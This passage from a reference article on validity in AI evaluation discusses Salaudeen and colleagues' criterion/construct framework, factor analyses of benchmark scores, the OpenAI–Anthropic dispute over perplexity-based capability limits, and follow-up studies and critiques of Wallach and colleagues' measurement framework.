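*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) begins with the claim that someone wants to make. People from both sides of the debate worked on it. Olawale Salaudeen had built ImageNot with Hardt, and Angelina Wang also co-wrote the paper by Wallach and colleagues.

Suppose a system does well on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Claiming that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook is a small inference, which anyone can test by giving it the questions. Claiming that it reasons like a human expert is a much larger one, because such reasoning also involves common sense and adaptability. Salaudeen and colleagues call something directly measurable, such as accuracy on the textbook questions, a criterion, and something like reasoning a construct. Evaluators who measure the same criterion they make a claim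 about mainly have to show that the questions cover it and that the result holds in other settings. If they use one criterion to predict another, they also need evidence that the first predicts the second, and claims about a construct need the most evidence.

Wallach and colleagues start with a concept and work towards a test, which suits people who are building a test. Most people who use AI evaluations start with a score that somebody else has published, and the approach of Salaudeen and colleagues is more practical for them. That approach also allows an imperfect test to support a narrow claim, but it helps less with the broad claims that cause most disputes. Salaudeen and colleagues say that evaluators need a map of how constructs relate to one another and to observations to support broad claims, and they acknowledge that AI research has no explicit one.

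Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, tries to find the capabilities in the scores themselves. The method comes from research on human abilities and assumes that

x = Lf + e

Here x is a model's list of scores, f is a shorter list of hidden capabilities, L is how strongly each score depends on each capability, and e is error. If scores on several tasks rise and fall together across thousands of models, the analysis attributes this to a shared capability.

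When Kearns applied the standard method to the 19 tasks, one capability accounted for 72% of the variation that the hidden capabilities explained, and it tended to rise with model size. Kearns suspected it was mostly a stand-in for size. In the thesis's own statistical model, each capability depends on size plus a remainder, and the scores are rescaled to allow for lucky guesses and for performance levelling off. With this model, the three largest capabilities accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%.

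Kearns concludes that including size revealed the dominant capability to be an illusion, but the thesis's results suggest that the change of scale was mostly responsible. A version with the new scale but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The new model predicted scores on tasks left out of the analysis with a lower average error than a rival method (1.156 against 1.473), but the difference was not statistically significant.

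Statistics can show that scores on sarcasm detection and causal judgment are correlated, but even with a better result, someone would still have to decide what to call that group of tasks and whether these 19 multiple-choice tasks are the right ones to analyze. The method is therefore more useful for checking a definition than for replacing one.

### Theorems and general reasoning

Mathematics is a hard case for the thesis that AI evaluation is a social science problem. AI models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A proof checker, a program that verifies each logical step, can confirm the result without a theory of reasoning or a panel of annotators. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem as mathematicians understand it, but experts can usually agree on that.

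In the terms of Salaudeen and colleagues, the proof is a criterion, and the evaluators have measured it directly. General reasoning is a construct, and one proof supports only a limited conclusion about it. We can't tell from the proof how many other problems the model failed on, how much the people running it helped, or whether it would identify a bad argument in a contract. Wallach and colleagues are therefore right about the broad claim, but their slogan is too general, because a computer can check the answers to some important questions about what AI can do.

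### The dispute over perplexity

A disagreement between two AI companies in late 2026 turned on a similar gap between what they can measure and what they want to know. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a company show adequate safeguards before it passes each one. According to The Next Web (November 2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, their suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

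perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

N is the number of tokens in the text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the ith token before seeing it. If a model gives every correct token a probability of 1/10, its perplexity is 10. A better model might give each one 1/5, for a perplexity of 5.

Four days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

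The dispute can be read as one about validity, though that interpretation is this reference's own and not either company's. The concept being measured is how far AI exceeds human ability, and the proposed indicator is perplexity. Kaplan objects that perplexity misses too much, and measuring it more precisely could not settle that conceptual debate. The worry about gaming is that a company could change the number without changing what the model can do. The worry about reinforcement learning concerns the consequences of measuring. If that training makes a model more capable without making it better at predicting text, a company could stay within the limit and still build the kind of system the limit was meant to hold back.

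Perplexity has the advantage of needing no answer key or human judges. It also tends to improve smoothly as models grow, whereas scores on particular tasks sometimes jump, so companies could use it to anticipate a limit.

Hardt's defense of benchmarks would not justify a regulatory limit on perplexity, though. A limit is a fixed point on a scale, so regulators would need to know what a given perplexity means. A reliable ranking would only show them which model was ahead. One way to find out what a given perplexity means is to compare models that share it on the abilities the limit is supposed to control. If they differ widely, the same limit would be too strict for some models and too loose for others.

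## How the paper has been used, tested and criticised

Some researchers have built new procedures on the framework, some have used its validity checks to audit other people's studies, and some have used its terms in their own arguments. A handful of papers can show how people use the framework, but not how many evaluators have adopted it.

### Building on the framework

Many evaluators now ask one language model to grade the output of another. For these evaluators, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) wrote *LLJ Cards*, a set of 45 questions on five cards about topics such as the setting, the concept and its definition, the judge model's setup and the checks on its scores. None of these researchers worked on the position paper. They draw mainly on Adcock and Collier, whose four levels give the cards their structure, and cite the 2024 version of Wallach and colleagues' paper as one of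 three works that adapt those levels to AI-generated text.

The cards leave out the background concept. Users have to state what they are evaluating, but they may take a definition from earlier research and don't have to say which rival meanings they rejected. This saves work but makes it harder for a critic to see that other meanings were available. The cards partly make up for this with questions about what the criteria miss, whose values they embed and whether anyone should evaluate the concept at all.

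Chehbouni and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong when a concept is left undefined. When Yuntao Bai and colleagues collected human judgments to train a harmless assistant, they left "harmlessness" undefined to encourage diversity. Later work found that data of this kind still tended to reflect Western and majority perspectives. Without a definition, whoever did the labeling had decided what counted as harmless. Chehbouni and colleagues illustrate their cards with three uses, but they do not test whether people who fill them in end up with better judges.

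In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) report that social scientists often skip the steps the position paper recommends when they use language models themselves, although the position paper treats social science as its model for good practice. Desai and Jacobs also co-wrote the position paper, and the new study uses that paper's types of validity as a checklist. They and Card searched 2,143 papers from eight leading journals and found 27 that used an LLM to measure a social concept. These contained 50 measurement tasks. In 29 of the tasks, the researchers referred to the concept by a word or short phrase and did not define it. For example, one prompt asked whether a post was offensive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, but did not define "offensive".

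For 8 of the tasks, the researchers reported no validation. For 28 of the other 42, they checked only one aspect of validity, most often by comparing the model's labels with labels from people or other software. Some of these comparisons were very small. One, for example, covered 50 of 68,000 posts. The position paper's advice is closer to what social science methodologists recommend than to what many social scientists do. The advice may still be good, but the study suggests that training in social science is not enough to make people follow it when they can get a number from a model with any prompt.

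Desai and colleagues also mention Halterman and Keith's 2025 finding that putting a detailed definition into a prompt sometimes made an LLM perform worse. Even an excellent definition does not guarantee that an LLM judge will follow it.

### Letting outsiders into the debate

Wallach and colleagues say that an explicit definition will let people without technical training join the debate over it. Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues (2026), in *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement*, tried this with "erasure", another harm that Corvi and colleagues had defined.

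Corvi and colleagues define erasure as speech that "invokes within-hierarchy similarity to disempower" social groups, and so entrenches a harmful hierarchy. A hierarchy here is any arrangement that gives some groups more power, status or resources than others. Roughly, speech erases a group when it treats people as more alike than they are, and this helps keep that group at a disadvantage.

The definition comes with 12 patterns. In six "equalizing" patterns, the speaker plays down differences in what groups need or have suffered, as in "No exceptions for [social group]!" In the other six, called "homogenizing", the speaker lumps groups together, denies that a group exists or excludes it, as in "There's no such thing as [social group]".

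Nguyen and colleagues held six two-hour workshops in New York with 23 participants in total. The participants described their own experiences, proposed definitions, wrote examples and sorted sentences into erasure, other harm and no harm. They saw Corvi and colleagues' definition only after these exercises.

Participants largely accepted the core of the definition, that erasure happens to people as members of groups and reinforces existing disadvantage. Many of their examples fitted the patterns. One participant, for instance, had identified as Taiwanese and was told "you're a Chinese guy". For six of the 12 patterns, however, nobody came up with an example. Participants agreed that these six were erasure after reading the list, but this is weak support, because Nguyen and colleagues noticed that people who saw the definition tended to say it looked reasonable.

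The participants had more trouble with exclusion. One of the patterns, denying fair access, includes the example "[Social group] only". Participants called a women-only event exclusionary but did not consider it erasure. They did count a version that told trans women to make their own spaces, because it implied that trans women are not women. An annotator who only matched sentences to the pattern would count both, while one who also asked whether each sentence entrenches a harmful hierarchy might count only the second and so report half as much erasure.

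Participants also questioned whether a dominant group can be erased. Many labeled "No straight people are allowed here" harmful but not erasure. Others wanted to know who was speaking, which is hard to answer when the text comes from a chatbot. One participant held Google more responsible for an AI summary than for a page of search results, because the results came from separate sources.

They found several things missing:

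- **Credit.** Some participants counted it as erasure when people take over a group's culture without acknowledging where it came from, and one gave the example of a company selling mahjong as its own creation.
- **Dismissive labels.** Some thought that calling people "anti-vaxxers" or "MAGA" erases them, because others then stop listening.
- **Omission and repetition.** In one scenario, a system kept writing love stories about heterosexual couples. A participant thought this would be erasure if the system still did it after 100 prompts.

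The last gap matters most for the framework's own example. If evaluators counted patterns output by output, as in the demeaning-text example, a hundred love stories about straight couples would probably score zero, because no single story is objectionable. Evaluators would have to score the stories as a set to capture this kind of erasure.

The workshops are a limited test of whether outsiders can take part. Eleven of the 23 participants used AI professionally, and some were AI researchers. The group also leaned liberal, which matters because the concept is political. The researchers still made the final decisions. They proposed adding the failure to credit a group's culture, but treated dismissive labels such as "MAGA" and "anti-vaxxer" as an open question because they refer to ideological positions rather than marginalized groups. Their reasoning is defensible, but a more conservative group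 might have contested it.

Still, the participants found gaps in a written definition within two hours, without needing to know how to audit a classifier. Nguyen and colleagues did not go on to build an instrument, so nobody knows yet whether the changes would produce better measurements.

### The work of writing a definition

Workshops and reading the research on a concept take time, so Agarwal and colleagues tested whether AI could do some of the work of defining hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy. They produced three definitions of each concept. For the first, they gave a model one prompt that explained the task, the format and the criteria for a good definition. For the second, AI agents reviewed the literature, simulated an expert discussion, and then drafted and criticized a definition in several rounds. They adapted the third from a published study. The AI drafts came from o3,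 which OpenAI announced at the end of 2024, so newer models might do better.

One expert per concept then spent about 15 hours assessing the three versions on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Concept | Quality | One prompt | Several AI agents | Published study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric | Clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | Link to observable features | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| | Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
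| Digital empathy | Clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| | Link to observable features | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| | Fineness of distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

Four of the six clarity scores are the lowest possible. Some definitions were circular, such as one that explained "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. A different definition relied on a search for "here for you", "listen" or "understand" to identify emotional support. A program can easily apply that rule, but it would miss support expressed in other words and count any sentence containing "listen".

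The published studies scored lowest on most of these qualities, but they were not written for this format, and Agarwal and colleagues regard the studies' scores as a lower bound. The result therefore does not show that AI writes better definitions than people.

The more elaborate AI process did not produce clearly better definitions than the single prompt. Its main advantage was a record of how it arrived at them, but the experts rated that record lower than the published studies for traceable decisions and real sources (3 versus 4 for hate-based rhetoric, and 2 versus 5 for empathy).

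Agarwal and colleagues used this formula to score how well one definition's labels predicted another's:

recoverability = 1 − CE/H

H is the uncertainty about a label before seeing the other definition's labels, and CE is the prediction error that remains afterwards. If H is 0.6 and CE is 0.3, the score is 0.5. For digital empathy, the two AI drafts predicted each other's labels with scores of 0.277 and 0.317, while every comparison with the published definition scored between 0.124 and 0.172. This is partly because the published study rates broad qualities on a scale, whereas the AI drafts sort texts into finer categories. But the same model wrote both drafts, so their similarity is not independent confirmation that either is right.

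AI can therefore produce a first draft with little effort, but someone still has to check it. An expert needed 15 hours to check three versions, or about five hours each. Both experts were co-authors, although they had no part in generating the definitions. The study did not test whether the drafts lead to better annotations or whether people who evaluate AI for a living would find them useful.

### What practitioners need

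*Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people whose jobs included testing LLM-based systems for harms such as stereotyping. Most worked at large technology companies or AI startups. The interviews took place between June and August 2024, before the first version of the position paper appeared, so the participants were not repeating its argument.

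All 12 had at least once decided against using a published instrument. Seven complained that the concepts behind such instruments lacked clear definitions or any link to existing theory, which is close to what Wallach and colleagues say. One had examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate speech detection and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. Another said that every public benchmark the team used had a few rows that made no sense.

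Better definitions would not have solved many of the other problems. Six participants distrusted public benchmarks because a model might have seen the questions in training. Some could not send customers' data to an outside tool, or could not use a dataset because of its license. One participant's organization wanted a short list of cases that must never fail, perhaps 30, and the participant did not know how to get such a list from a large benchmark. Several gave low priority to measuring a harm if they had no clear way to reduce it.

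Every participant had also rejected instruments that did not fit their system closely enough. The framework helps because a written definition is easier to adapt than one that exists only inside a classifier. But it also adds work, since evaluators are supposed to repeat the validity checks in each new setting, and one participant said it was hard to get time even to look for existing tools.

Harvey and colleagues do not claim to know how common these problems are. They sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and interviewed one. The other interviewees came through professional contacts, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with published tests may also have been more willing to talk.

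Most of the people who wrote these three studies also wrote the position paper: five of six authors on the workshop study, seven of nine on the AI-drafts study and six of seven on the interview study. They are open about the weaknesses of their work, but tests by people with no stake in the framework would be more convincing. The studies also don't show whether the framework leads to better decisions, which is the outcome that matters most to a company or regulator. None of them compares the decisions of a team that used the framework with those of a team that did not, and people could improve a definition of erasure without making better decisions as a result.

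### Critics who want more than valid measurement

In *Measuring the Machine*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, Johnson (2026) argues that instruments help to create what they measure. Johnson cites Jacobs and Wallach's paper on fairness but not the position paper, so the thesis offers a different view of evaluation rather than a reply.

For example, Johnson asked Google's LaMDA model a question about family in May 2022 and got different answers after small changes of wording, such as "unimportant" for "not important". Johnson thinks the model has no fixed attitude and that each prompt helps produce the answer, whereas many evaluators would say the wording had added error to a measurement of the model's real attitude. On this view, evaluators should describe the range of answers a model gives instead of reducing them to one verdict. Johnson's own benchmark compares a model's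 distribution of answers with people's responses to the World Values Survey, an international poll. However, it averages over several wordings of each question, so in practice Johnson also treats some of the effect of wording as something to remove.

This objection is more serious for claims that a system has certain values or a certain capacity for reasoning, because these assume something fairly stable about the system. It is less serious for a count of demeaning comparisons, which describes a set of outputs and does not assume that the system has an attitude behind them. Johnson also worries that a single standard will push aside other people's values. Evaluators who follow Wallach and colleagues can partly address this concern by publishing results under several definitions.

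Branford and Kraft discuss the position paper briefly, using its four levels to explain why benchmarks often lack validity. They welcome attempts to improve benchmarks, but warn that treating the problems with evaluation only as technical faults to repair ignores who decides what counts as progress.

Branford and Kraft argue that researchers direct their work towards benchmarks on which a high score brings prestige, citations and public trust. Well-funded institutions create many of the most popular benchmarks and can best afford to compete on them. Work that the prominent benchmarks do not measure, such as building systems for languages with little training data, gets less attention. Following the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, Branford and Kraft call this a structural injustice, meaning one that can arise from many ordinary decisions without anyone intending harm. They consider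 it avoidable because the most powerful companies could change the system.

Even a perfect definition of mathematical reasoning would not have removed outsiders' reasons to doubt o3's score on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. OpenAI paid for the benchmark's creation, and neither OpenAI nor Epoch AI, which built it, disclosed this until OpenAI released o3. The promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

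Branford and Kraft describe powerlessness as taking part without authority over the terms. By that standard, the workshop participants were still fairly powerless, because they could object to the definition of erasure but the researchers decided which objections to act on. Branford and Kraft want regulators to set up forums where people can deliberate about evaluations and contest them. They say little about how a forum would settle on a definition when its members disagree, but evaluators need a definition before they can build an instrument.

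Wallach and colleagues accept part of this criticism. Their validity checks include the consequences of measurement, and they acknowledge that better measurement doesn't necessarily lead to better policy. A company could accurately count the demeaning text its system produces and release the system anyway. Nguyen and colleagues add that someone could use a good measure of erasure for censorship, for example to remove posts that expose misconduct.
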